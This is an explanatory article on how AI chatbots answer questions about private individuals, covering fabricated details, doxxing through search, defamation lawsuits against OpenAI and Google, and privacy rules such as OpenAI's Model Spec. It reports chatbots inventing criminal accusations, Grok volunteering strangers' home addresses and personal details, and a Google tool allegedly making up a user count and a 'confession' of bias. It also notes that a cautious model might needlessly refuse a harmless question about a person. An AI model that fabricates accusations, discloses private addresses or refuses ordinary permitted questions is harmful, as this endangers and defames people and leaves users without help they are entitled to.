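# How AI assistants should answer questions about named private individuals

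## What can go wrong when a chatbot is asked about an ordinary person

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to find out about other people, including new neighbours, job applicants and people they are due to meet for dinner. Many of the people they ask about are private individuals, meaning living people with no public office, fame or public role that bears on the question. Dana Ostrell, an invented example, is a dental technician who makes crowns and bridges in a small laboratory, and almost nothing on the web mentions her. When someone asks a chatbot "Who is Dana Ostrell?", it may answer from what the model learned in training or from web pages it looks up, and these two methods go wrong in different ways.

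### An answer from memory

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. When a chatbot answers from memory, it produces the reply this way, without a search. Developers train the model by feeding it an enormous quantity of text and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions fit that text well. The model contains no file on Dana Ostrell. If thousands of documents had described her, training would have made the right words likely after her name, as it does for a head of state.

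The training data may contain only one document about Dana Ostrell, or none, but the model still calculates a most likely next word. After "Dana Ostrell is a", the likely continuations are those that follow names in published biographies, and people publish far more biographies of novelists and professors than of dental technicians. The reply might begin by calling her a ceramic artist, with nothing in the wording to show that this is a guess. After those words, the model is also more likely to add a gallery and a birth year.

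Developers train their models not to make up answers, with some success. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a competing signal that switches the circuit off. When asked about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the model declined to answer, but when the researchers forced the "known answer" signal on, it stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. If this holds more widely, a chatbot may be more likely to invent details about someone whose name appeared on a few staff lists in its training data than about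 someone whose name never appeared there. However, the evidence comes from one model and from a method that captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

Researchers call rarely mentioned subjects the "long tail" of knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web text as steeply skewed, with most knowledge appearing infrequently and therefore at risk of being lost or distorted. According to earlier studies summarized in *PhantomBench* (2026), the rarer a concept is in training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. *RPDR* (2026), a paper on answering long-tail questions, adds that models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. A model could therefore attribute a better-known Ostrell's career to Dana.

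Those papers deal with concepts and quiz-like facts. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026), 303 ordinary residents of the European Union checked what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, associated with their full names. Participants chose features such as eye colour or employer, and the researchers' tool made the model complete short fragments about each one. The model's top guess was right 45 per cent of the time, but accuracy varied widely by feature. It gave the correct sex or gender in about 94 per cent of cases and the correct native language in roughly three quarters. It got the occupation right for 2 people out of 30, the date of birth for 2 out of 44 and the employer for 1 out of 7.

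The counts are small, and the prompts made the model complete a phrase where a chatbot might have said that it did not know. The prompts also included the first two characters of the true answer among random alternatives, which can only have helped, yet the model still did poorly on jobs. A name gives clues to a person's sex and language but hardly any to their employer. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50 per cent accuracy, against 28 per cent for those who thought it did not. The model may also have memorised some details, since accuracy was about twice as high for those that participants had seen or put online.

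A chatbot's answer to "Who is Dana Ostrell?" may be mostly wrong, and the person asking will have trouble noticing because they don't already know the answer and Dana has no encyclopaedia entry to check it against. Asking again is a weak check, since a model can repeat the same error. In a companion test on famous people, Staufer and Morehouse found that many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness, with high consistency but little accuracy. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, cite evidence that many users believe fluent text when it has no visible contradictions, and a study whose participants tended to trust advice from AI more than advice from experts. Dana could easily correct the reply, but she is not in the conversation and may never hear of it.

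### An answer from search

When a chatbot searches, the model writes a query, a search engine returns pages, and the software copies text from them into the model's input. The model still composes its reply word by word, but now uses that text as well. Suppose the search for Dana returns an old staff list from a laboratory she has left, a people-search site with her current home address, and a newspaper report on the drink-driving conviction of a different Dana Ostrell. A reply that faithfully combines these pages will name the wrong employer, attribute the other woman's conviction to her, and give her home address to a stranger.

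Magnussen and Böhme separate errors of retrieval, where the source is already wrong or out of date and the model copies it correctly, from errors of processing, where the source is right and the model alters it. They want tests to concentrate on processing errors, because the model introduces those itself. Both kinds do Dana the same damage, but they need different fixes, because a model that copies perfectly will still repeat an out-of-date staff list.

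Search also lets a chatbot find details that it may have barely learned in training. In December 2025, Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* reported a test of the free web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Reporters at the technology site Futurism entered the names of 33 non-public people, in some cases adding only the word "address". Ten queries immediately produced a correct, current home address, seven an old address, four a correct work address, and twelve somebody else's details. Grok often added phone numbers, emails and relatives that nobody had asked for. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests. The test was too small and narrow to give a rate for chatbots in general, but it found two separate harms, revealing where people live and confusing them with someone else.

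### False statements and true ones

A chatbot can harm Dana with true statements as well as false ones. She might lose a tenancy over the false conviction, and a violent former partner might use her true address to come to her door. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the privacy organisation EPIC, points out that abusive people have for decades used data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, to find, stalk and even murder their victims. Futurism's screenshots show at least some of Grok's addresses attributed to such a broker. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes the disclosures as harm that has already happened rather than as a risk. Other accurate details can also do harm. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*, Grok reportedly volunteered an adult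 performer's correct legal name and birthdate, which she said she had worked to keep private, and impersonation accounts then appeared.

Greater accuracy therefore fixes only the false statements. If xAI had made Grok perfectly accurate before the Futurism test, it would have protected the strangers whose details came up by mistake. That would have been a real gain, since a stalker sent to the wrong house can still endanger the people who live there. But Grok would also have given out seven current addresses in place of old ones. Magnussen and Böhme, who want developers to take accuracy far more seriously, concede that a person who wishes to hide something may not welcome an improvement. Even when a chatbot has every fact about Dana right, there is still the question of whether it should give out her address.

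The address was already on the web, but such information is often on crowded sites that are hard to work through. Harrison Dupré found Grok efficient at sifting these sites and matching the results against social media, workplace pages and school records, which saves effort for the person Dana would least like to help.

Some incidents mix truth and falsehood, as when a chatbot gives out a working phone number but is wrong about whose it is. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man whose number Gemini and ChatGPT gave out as the contact for businesses such as cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. Between August and October, he received at least eight calls or messages from customers with questions and complaints. Gizmodo (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who began getting customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Accuracy would have helped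 in these cases, because customers with the right number would have had no reason to call a stranger.

### Eight kinds of error

"Wrong" covers a good deal. Magnussen and Böhme sort errors in personal data into eight kinds, which the table applies to Dana.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The reply contains invented information | Dana has a fraud conviction; no such case exists |
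| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it changes | Dana reported a theft at work; the reply makes her the thief |
| Relation | Two parties have a real connection, but the reply changes its nature | Dana makes crowns for a clinic; the reply makes her its employee |
| Identity | Details of people with the same or similar names get mixed | Dana acquires another Dana Ostrell's bankruptcy |
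| Time | Information is out of date or attached to the wrong period | Dana "works at" a laboratory she left years ago |
| Location | A place is wrong | The reply gives the laboratory's town as her home town |
| Context | True material appears in the wrong setting | Her line as a poisoner in an amateur play becomes a confession |
| Inference | The reply draws a conclusion that the information does not support | Dana is a woman, so the reply calls her a mother |

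A chatbot makes a relation error when it misstates a person's real connection to something. If it invents the connection, that is an error of fact. A chatbot that described Arve Hjalmar Holmen as a convicted murderer made an error of fact, because he had no link to any murder. Bing Copilot made relation errors when it accused the journalist Martin Bernklau of real crimes he had reported on, because it changed his role from reporter to perpetrator. One reply can also contain several errors. If Dana kills an opponent in a video game and a chatbot reports that she killed someone and is ruthless, it has lost the context and added an inference.

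The scheme rests on thin evidence, as the paper acknowledges. A search of incident databases, complaints and the research literature found very few documented cases, and the initial list of five kinds of error grew to eight after discussions with experts. The paper says there may be more. The scheme works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show which kind of error is most common.

Several of the eight are not "hallucinations" in the usual sense of fluent text that the model has made up. A model that repeats an old staff list, for example, has invented nothing. Magnussen and Böhme compare three influential definitions of hallucination and find no consensus. Under one, by Bang and colleagues, an answer that agrees with the training data but is wrong because the world has since changed is not a hallucination. The definition also excludes mix-ups between people who share a name, misunderstandings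 of time, and answers that mislead by leaving something out. Checking only that each claim has a source would not catch the error in the reply about Dana's drink-driving, because every claim in it has a source, which is about another woman.

### Three replies and three legal terms

Instead of simply answering, a chatbot can abstain, refuse or hedge, and people often confuse these responses. Abstaining means saying "I don't know" for lack of reliable information: "I don't have reliable information about anyone called Dana Ostrell." Refusing means declining to give information, whether or not the chatbot has it: "I won't give out Dana Ostrell's home address, but I can help you write to her at work." Hedging means giving the information and marking it as uncertain: "One laboratory's staff page lists a Dana Ostrell as a dental technician, though she may not be the person you mean."

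A chatbot does harm when it chooses wrongly between refusing, abstaining and hedging. If it refuses with "I can't discuss Dana Ostrell's criminal record" when it should have abstained by saying it doesn't know, it suggests that she has a record. If it makes up a conviction and hedges by saying "Dana Ostrell may have a fraud conviction", the reader still associates her with fraud.

If the reply does harm Dana, defamation and data protection law may cover parts of the problem. Defamation is, roughly, telling a third party something false about a person that damages their reputation, though the exact test varies from country to country. Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so it includes both Dana's job title and a false conviction next to her name. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter on European data protection law, distinguishes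 two problems, much as described above: a model may expose sensitive data from its training, and its false outputs may breach the legal principle that personal data should be accurate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right to rectification, which lets them make an organisation correct inaccurate personal data about them. Dana could use this right against the false conviction but not against the disclosure of her home address, because the address is correct. For that she would have to try the GDPR's separate right to erasure.

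## What courts have decided about false statements by chatbots

If a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that Dana Ostrell has a fraud conviction, her most obvious legal claim is defamation. The details vary between US states, but she would generally have to prove that the company behind the chatbot made a false and damaging statement of fact about her to someone else, that the company was at fault, and that she suffered harm. Judges developed these tests for newspapers, broadcasters and neighbours, who usually know what they are saying, whereas a chatbot writes a new statement for a single reader and nobody at the company sees it first. Courts have only started to deal with this difference, and none of the four cases below has yet ended in an award of damages.

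### A false statement of fact

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link he had provided. After further queries, it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

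According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI's broadest defence was that a chatbot's output is "probabilistic" and so can never be a factual assertion. Accepting that argument would have ended almost every case of this kind. Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, without a trial, on narrower grounds on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her reasoning, which considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", he had seen its repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. A reasonable reader who knew this would have checked the accusation before taking it as fact.

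Riehl was unusually well informed, though. Dana's landlord may never have caught a chatbot making something up, and doesn't sit on a board, as Riehl did, where the truth could be learned the same day. Judge Cason did not have to decide how a reader like the landlord would understand the same words. Her decision also comes from a trial court, so other courts are free to disagree with it.

### Publication to a third party

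In defamation law, a company "publishes" a statement when someone other than its subject receives it, so a single recipient, such as a landlord, is enough. In the Walters case, OpenAI argued that it had not published the statement because its terms of use make users responsible for their output, but Judge Cason decided the case on other grounds. Most claimants will have more difficulty proving that anyone else saw the statement.

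Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He listed 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. They included accusations of sexual assault, a conviction for violating a restraining order, and a part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not argue that the statements are true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a company spokesman as saying that the issues mostly concerned errors by Bard, an older chatbot, which Google had addressed in 2023, but Starbuck dates all 22 statements to 2025.

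In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because Starbuck had not said who received the statements. Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July 2026. Starbuck had described two people who approached him about statements they had received from a Google tool. He also relied on a reply from Google's AI that gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received false statements about him. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on an AI he himself called a habitual source of falsehoods. The objection is reasonable, because a chatbot does not normally have access to the company's usage records and may have made up the number as well.

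The judge let the allegation stand because, on a motion to dismiss, a Delaware court assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people would eventually have to give their names and testify. The ruling lets Starbuck look for evidence, and Google may still win. No later ruling in the case seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

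Judge Adams disagreed with the Georgia court on one point that could help Dana. Google argued that Starbuck had to show that readers believed the statements, which Walters had been unable to show. But Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory.

### Fault, and why it matters who is suing

In the United States, the fault a claimant must prove depends on whether the claimant is a public figure. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later Supreme Court rulings, public officials and public figures must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Courts call this "actual malice", though it does not require spite.

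In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed states to set a lower standard for private people, as long as the standard requires some fault. Most states chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The Court reasoned that public figures can usually answer a falsehood through the media, and that most of them have accepted closer scrutiny by seeking a public role. Dana, who makes dental crowns, has no radio programme on which to reply and has not sought a public role.

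Negligence can still be difficult to prove. Judge Cason classed Walters as a public figure, but she found that he would also have lost under the lower standard of negligence. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make things up. She answered that his argument would make companies liable no matter how much care they took (strict liability), and that no developer could then operate a model like ChatGPT. Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and how OpenAI fell short. He offered none, and he did not rebut an OpenAI expert who called the company's efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading".

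A better-prepared claimant might make a stronger argument on this element. According to Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard against which a court would judge it, because it is the dominant company. But what counts as reasonable care changes as practices change. Precautions that were experimental when Riehl typed his question may be ordinary now, and a claimant could ask why one chatbot lacks a check that its competitors use.

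Plaintiffs may find it easiest to show fault by showing that the company already knew. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output was probably false. Starbuck says he told Google repeatedly. He posted on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging the company and senior staff, and exchanged emails with an employee who tried to help. In July and August 2025 he sent two written notices, which Google's legal department received. All 22 statements came after those notices.

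Judge Adams held that the notices could support a finding of actual malice if they identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and if those people could have acted but did not. She had not seen the notices, so Starbuck still has to prove this. He will also have to prove what particular people at Google knew, because knowledge somewhere in a large company is not legally enough. Google argued that its legal department was the wrong recipient, but the judge would not assume, before any evidence, that the department had no responsibility for what the AI published.

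Starbuck's second theory of malice is that Google's AI generated a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) notes that the judge called this "sensational". The judge allowed the theory for now, but a chatbot's account of why its makers built it as they did is weak evidence, for the same reason that its count of users is. The notices seem more useful to anyone else.

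### Harm

Walters admitted in sworn testimony that he had suffered no actual damage. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked for a retraction, as he was required to do. According to Eric Goldman's blog, the lawsuit was so poor that it offers only limited lessons about when an AI company might be liable. That seems right, and the case does not prove that chatbots cannot defame people.

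Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a much stronger claim of harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers told them that, according to Google, the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued Wolf River. The company's March 2025 complaint describes a customer who ended a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that the claims were false. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

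No court has tested those figures. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling settled only where the case will be heard. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) rates the case as considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business.

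The harm from a false statement does not have to be financial. Google wanted Tennessee law to apply to Starbuck, who lives there, because Tennessee courts do not presume that a defamatory statement caused damage. Judge Adams replied that those courts do accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress. Starbuck had said that he feared an attack on his family amid death threats, and this was enough for his case to continue.

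### A German court that did not ask about fault

The clearest defeat for an AI company so far came in a Munich case where the claimants did not have to prove fault. German law lets a person or company demand that someone stop making an unlawful statement, even if it was made innocently.

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary shown with the search results, answered "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with companies accused of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about such a company, did not mention the publisher. The same kind of conflation could lead an assistant to attribute another woman's conviction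 to Dana.

The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. After a hearing on 23 April, the regional court LG München I (2026) granted an interim injunction on 28 May in case 26 O 869/26. This is a provisional order that a court can make quickly and on a lower standard of proof than a full trial requires. Google must not repeat most of the disputed statements and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

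Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information. The court disagreed because the overview answered the question in its own words, sorted the supposed warning signs under a heading and advised readers what to do. Most importantly, it made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court treated the statements as Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but considers the theory of liability far from ordinary.

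Germany's highest civil court had earlier excused search engines from checking the pages they list. It reasoned that people cannot sensibly use the internet without search engines and that a search company cannot investigate every website. The Munich court found that neither reason applies to AI Overviews. People can navigate the web without them, and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

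The court also required Google to prove that the damaging factual claims were true. Google produced complaints from review sites, but the court did not accept unknown reviewers' statements as proof. The publisher lost on a less serious claim, that it worked with a certain debt collection company. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

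The ruling may be overturned. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google told Reuters it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal.

### Warnings, links and earlier complaints

The Georgia court relied partly on OpenAI's disclaimers to find that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, and it also treated them as evidence that OpenAI had been careful. In Munich, Google similarly argued that users know they must not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court answered that a speaker normally remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with some research. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline that makes sense by itself, since many people read no further. It added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

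The two courts were deciding somewhat different questions. Judge Cason considered what one sceptical journalist had understood, whereas the Munich court had to decide whether Google could keep showing the text to anyone who searched. The Munich court found no sign in the overview that its content might be unreliable, so it never had to say what difference a prominent warning would have made. Given what it said about headlines, a warning probably would not have changed much. In Delaware, Judge Adams put off the question because she wanted evidence of which warnings Google had shown, how prominently, and to which users.

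The Munich court was open to the idea that Google need only check a particular overview after someone reports it. It did not have to decide this, because the publisher had complained by email and by form and Google had still not checked the text against its sources. Google also wanted to be required to act only on obvious violations. The court refused because victims cannot sue the linked websites over a claim those sites never made, and under this limit they could not make Google act either unless the falsehood was obvious.

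By then Google was showing a different overview, which included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The change did not end the case, because the output varies from one search to the next, Google could not rule out that the old claims would return, and it had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if they did.

### Section 230

In the United States, another defence could override much of this. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, an online service cannot be treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a forum post usually has to sue the author and not the forum. The immunity does not cover content that the service itself helped to create.

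When a chatbot answers from memory and makes up a conviction for Dana, it is hard to name anyone else who provided the statement. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh discusses this point in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), whose summary states that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. If the conviction appears in no document and the user did not suggest it, a company would struggle to argue that the model only recombined what other people wrote or that the user's prompt drew the statement out.

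The defence is stronger when the chatbot answers from search results. If it quotes a newspaper's false report about Dana word for word, the falsehood came from the newspaper, but if it merges that report with a staff list and concludes that the laboratory employs a criminal, the company's software has added a claim. Many answers fall between these two cases, and a court would have to decide how much rewording turns someone else's information into the company's.

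None of the three American cases has decided whether Section 230 applies. Judge Cason did not rely on it, Google did not raise it in the motion that Judge Adams decided, and the January ruling on Wolf River was about a deadline. Google may still raise it. The Munich court considered a similar question under the European Digital Services Act, which protects companies that merely host other people's content. It ruled that the Act did not protect Google because the overview was Google's own content. That ruling would not bind an American court, which would probably also care that the overview contained claims its sources did not.

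### A plaintiff nobody has heard of

A radio host, an activist, a publisher and a solar company brought these four cases. Dana would have an easier case in some respects than Walters and Starbuck, because in an American court she would usually have to prove only negligence. The Munich court derived the publisher's protection from a right that belongs primarily to individuals, so its reasoning should cover her at least as well. She could also use data protection law, which the court could not apply to companies.

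Dana would first have to find out what the chatbot had said about her. Wolf River noticed that it was losing contracts, and its customers explained why. A rejected tenant usually hears only that the flat has gone to someone else. If Dana becomes suspicious and asks the chatbot about herself, it may repeat the false conviction, but a statement shown only to her has not been published to a third party. It may also give a completely different answer from the one the landlord saw. In Munich, emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page helped establish what Google had displayed. Dana would need the landlord to have kept something similar and to be willing to share it.

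If the landlord does hand over a screenshot, Dana must then show that the statement refers to her, which could be difficult if another Dana Ostrell really has a conviction. It would help if the landlord's question mentioned her laboratory. She has never complained to the company, so she cannot argue that it knew the statement was false. She would have to prove negligence, probably with an expert witness who costs more than the deposit on the flat. If she uses the chatbot herself, its terms might also require her to go to arbitration instead of court. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that *Battle v. Microsoft*, a dispute over confusion between people with the same name, went to arbitration.

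Harm is difficult to prove when only one person saw the output. The landlord may have rejected Dana because he had other applicants or disliked her references. If he didn't believe the chatbot and let her the flat anyway, her case would look more like Walters's. But a tiny audience does not rule out a claim. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. Because the report was not a matter of public concern, the Supreme Court allowed the contractor to recover presumed damages, which require no proof of a specific loss, without showing actual malice. A chatbot's answer to a landlord is more like that credit report than a newspaper article. Whether Dana could use the precedent would depend on her state, since some, like Tennessee, do not presume damage.

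An injunction like the one in Munich would suit her better, because she would not have to put a monetary value on losing the flat, but it would not get the flat back. Most people in her position will never sue, so a developer should not take a lack of lawsuits as a sign that its chatbot does them no harm.

### What the rulings imply for design

The rulings are too few and too provisional to use as a specification, but developers control much of what the parties argued about.

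A complaint has to reach someone who can change the output. In the Munich case, Google lost time by telling lawyers who had emailed a complaint to use a form instead, and the court counted both complaints against it. Under American law, engineers' knowledge of a complaint could become evidence of actual malice, which may give companies a reason to keep complaints from them. Doing so is risky given Judge Adams's treatment of the legal department, and it would not have helped Google in Munich, where fault did not matter.

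Once Dana has reported that the chatbot falsely said she had a conviction, the developer has to stop it from making that claim in any wording. That means asking the chatbot about her in many ways, such as "Is Dana Ostrell trustworthy?" or "Has the dental technician Dana Ostrell ever been in court?", with search on and off. The developer should repeat the tests when it changes the model. Google merged Bard into Gemini in 2024, and Judge Adams thought it possible that the newer product shared the older one's defects. The Munich court was similarly concerned that a false statement that had disappeared might come back.

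Warnings are worth including, but developers should not rely on them. Under the Georgia ruling, they help a company's defense, at least when the reader is as wary as Riehl. A general notice that AI can make mistakes won't show Dana's landlord which part of the answer is wrong. A warning inside the answer is more useful to him: "This court report names a Dana Ostrell but gives no age or occupation, so it may be about someone else." But he would still see her name next to a conviction, so an assistant that cannot tell whose conviction it is would usually do better to leave it out.

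Before showing a damaging claim, a system can check whether the cited page contains the claim and is about the same person. The Munich court said Google could have made this comparison, and it may be the most useful precaution. It would have caught the Munich error, because the law firm's warning never mentioned the publisher. It might also have caught the error about Wolf River, which alleges that none of the pages Google cited reported such a lawsuit. The check will not catch a page that is itself wrong, and the Munich court's view of the customer reviews suggests that a source of that quality would not have been enough anyway. A chatbot answering from memory has no page to compare, so an accusation against Dana that comes only from memory fails the check, and the assistant should say that it has no reliable information about her.

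## Deciding who counts as private and what may be said

An assistant can have good reason not to repeat what a page says about Dana Ostrell, even when the page is accurate and certainly about the right person. It has to consider what public role she has, what kind of fact the user wants, why the user seems to want it, and where the fact comes from. No single factor settles the matter. For example, an assistant can properly confirm that Dana makes dental crowns even though she has no public role, and few people would want a chatbot to name a prime minister's therapist despite the prime minister's very large public role.

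### How public a person is, and about what

A person can be public in some respects and private in others, so a single label doesn't settle what an assistant may say about them. In *Gertz*, a defamation case, the US Supreme Court recognised that someone who joins a particular public controversy can become a public figure for that controversy alone. The Court was deciding how much fault a claimant must prove over a false statement, not which true facts a stranger may have, but the same distinction is useful here. A public role makes it acceptable to share the facts that help people deal with someone in that role or judge how they perform it.

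A local shopkeeper is a private person with a small public role. Customers need her opening hours and business phone number, and they have a fair interest in knowing about a fine for selling unsafe food. They have no such interest in her divorce, which has nothing to do with the shop. Many small traders work from home, so their business address is also their home address. If she publishes the address for customers, an assistant can give it to someone who asks where the shop is, but it should not give it to someone who asks where she lives.

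People who once attracted public attention are harder to classify as private or public. William James Sidis was a child prodigy who lectured at Harvard at eleven and spent his adult life avoiding publicity. *The New Yorker* tracked him down in 1937 and described his rented room and clerical work. He sued, and in 1940 a federal appeals court ruled against him. The judges thought the profile merciless but held that the public could still take an interest in what had become of him. The ruling protects a magazine from paying damages, but it does not oblige an AI assistant to share everything a magazine may legally publish.

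When someone has gone viral, it helps to distinguish questions about the event from questions about the person. A user who asks about a famous video already knows of the event, and the assistant can explain it, usually without adding a name. An employer who asks about a job applicant by name may know nothing of the video. If the assistant volunteers it, the employer will learn about a brief bad moment from years ago before learning anything else about the applicant.

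The direction matters even more for victims of crime. Most of them did nothing to enter public life, and countries disagree about how far to shield them. English law gives people who report sexual offences lifelong anonymity in the press. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that a newspaper could not be made to pay damages for printing a rape victim's name that it had lawfully taken from a police report. Unless the victim has chosen to speak publicly, an assistant used in both countries gains very little by giving the name where the law allows it, because it can explain the crime, the trial and the sentence without naming the victim.

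A celebrity's relatives get a little publicity from the relationship. Many people may know that a novelist has a son, but where he goes to school is not part of her public role. In 2008, the English Court of Appeal let a privacy claim go forward on behalf of J. K. Rowling's young son, after a photographer took his picture in his pushchair on a public street. The judges considered the child's position separately from his mother's fame. An assistant should do the same and treat a relative as private until the relative does something public.

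The age of a conviction matters, and so does what the person has done since. In *NT1 and NT2 v Google* (2018), two businessmen asked the English High Court to make Google remove search results about convictions from many years earlier. The judge ordered removal for the man who had shown remorse and whose past had little bearing on his current work, but refused it for the other, who had committed a more serious business offence, had not accepted his guilt and was still in business. An assistant can likewise consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, and whether it bears on what the user needs to decide.

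### The kind of fact and its source

An assistant should be careful with some facts whoever they concern. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin, and it separately restricts the use of criminal records. Home addresses fall into neither category, though disclosing one can be dangerous, so an assistant cannot rely on legal categories alone. It should also consider what a hostile person could do with the answer. Addresses, daily routines, children's schools and current whereabouts let somebody turn up in person, and an assistant cannot take them back once it has disclosed them.

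The source affects the decision because it often shows who the information was meant for. Dana's laboratory lists her on its staff page so that dentists know who makes their crowns. A professional register exists so that patients and employers can check credentials. A people-search site sells addresses to anyone, usually without asking the people who live there. A leaked customer database was never meant to be public.

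An assistant answering from memory generally cannot tell which of these a detail came from. That is one reason not to give contact details or sensitive facts about private individuals from memory, and another is that they may be false.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains the most detailed public rule on this subject. The first draft, in May 2024, already listed "Protect people's privacy" among its rules. The October 2025 Model Spec tells the assistant to turn down any request for "private or sensitive information about people", including details that anyone could find online (OpenAI, 2025). The rule has "root" authority, the highest level, so neither users nor businesses that build products on the model can switch it off. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the assistant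 should be able to give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

Three examples show how OpenAI wants the rule to work. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email, the assistant should provide the office details, and refusing on privacy grounds counts as a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the assistant should decline and offer official channels. If a user asks for a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, the assistant should provide names and contact details, since these people are advertising for customers.

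In the last example, a user wants to propose a partnership to Acme, an invented company, and asks for every employee's email, home address, phone number, social security number and credit card details. The assistant should decline to share the private details but suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI marks as wrong both a bare refusal and a plan to scrape professional networking sites, guess email addresses until some work, and look up homes on a city property map.

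None of the three cases covers a plain question like "Who is Dana Ostrell?" Dana isn't an official or a trader looking for customers, and the user hasn't asked for her credit card number. The rule seems to allow a reply that gives her job from the laboratory's own staff page, because a job title published for work is hardly private in that setting. But a cautious model could just as easily refuse because the question asks for "information about people". The Acme example leaves a similar gap, since the model reply lists home addresses and phone numbers among the things it won't share but doesn't mention work emails.

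OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's examples often use a hard prompt near a decision boundary. The request for Acme employees' credit card details is far from any such boundary.

Another rule covers material that users provide. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, OpenAI wants the assistant to make it, reasoning that reformatting a file the user already has adds little risk. By the same reasoning, an assistant can help a dentist reply to an angry email from Dana, even though nobody has published the email, but it should not use her signature to find out more about her.

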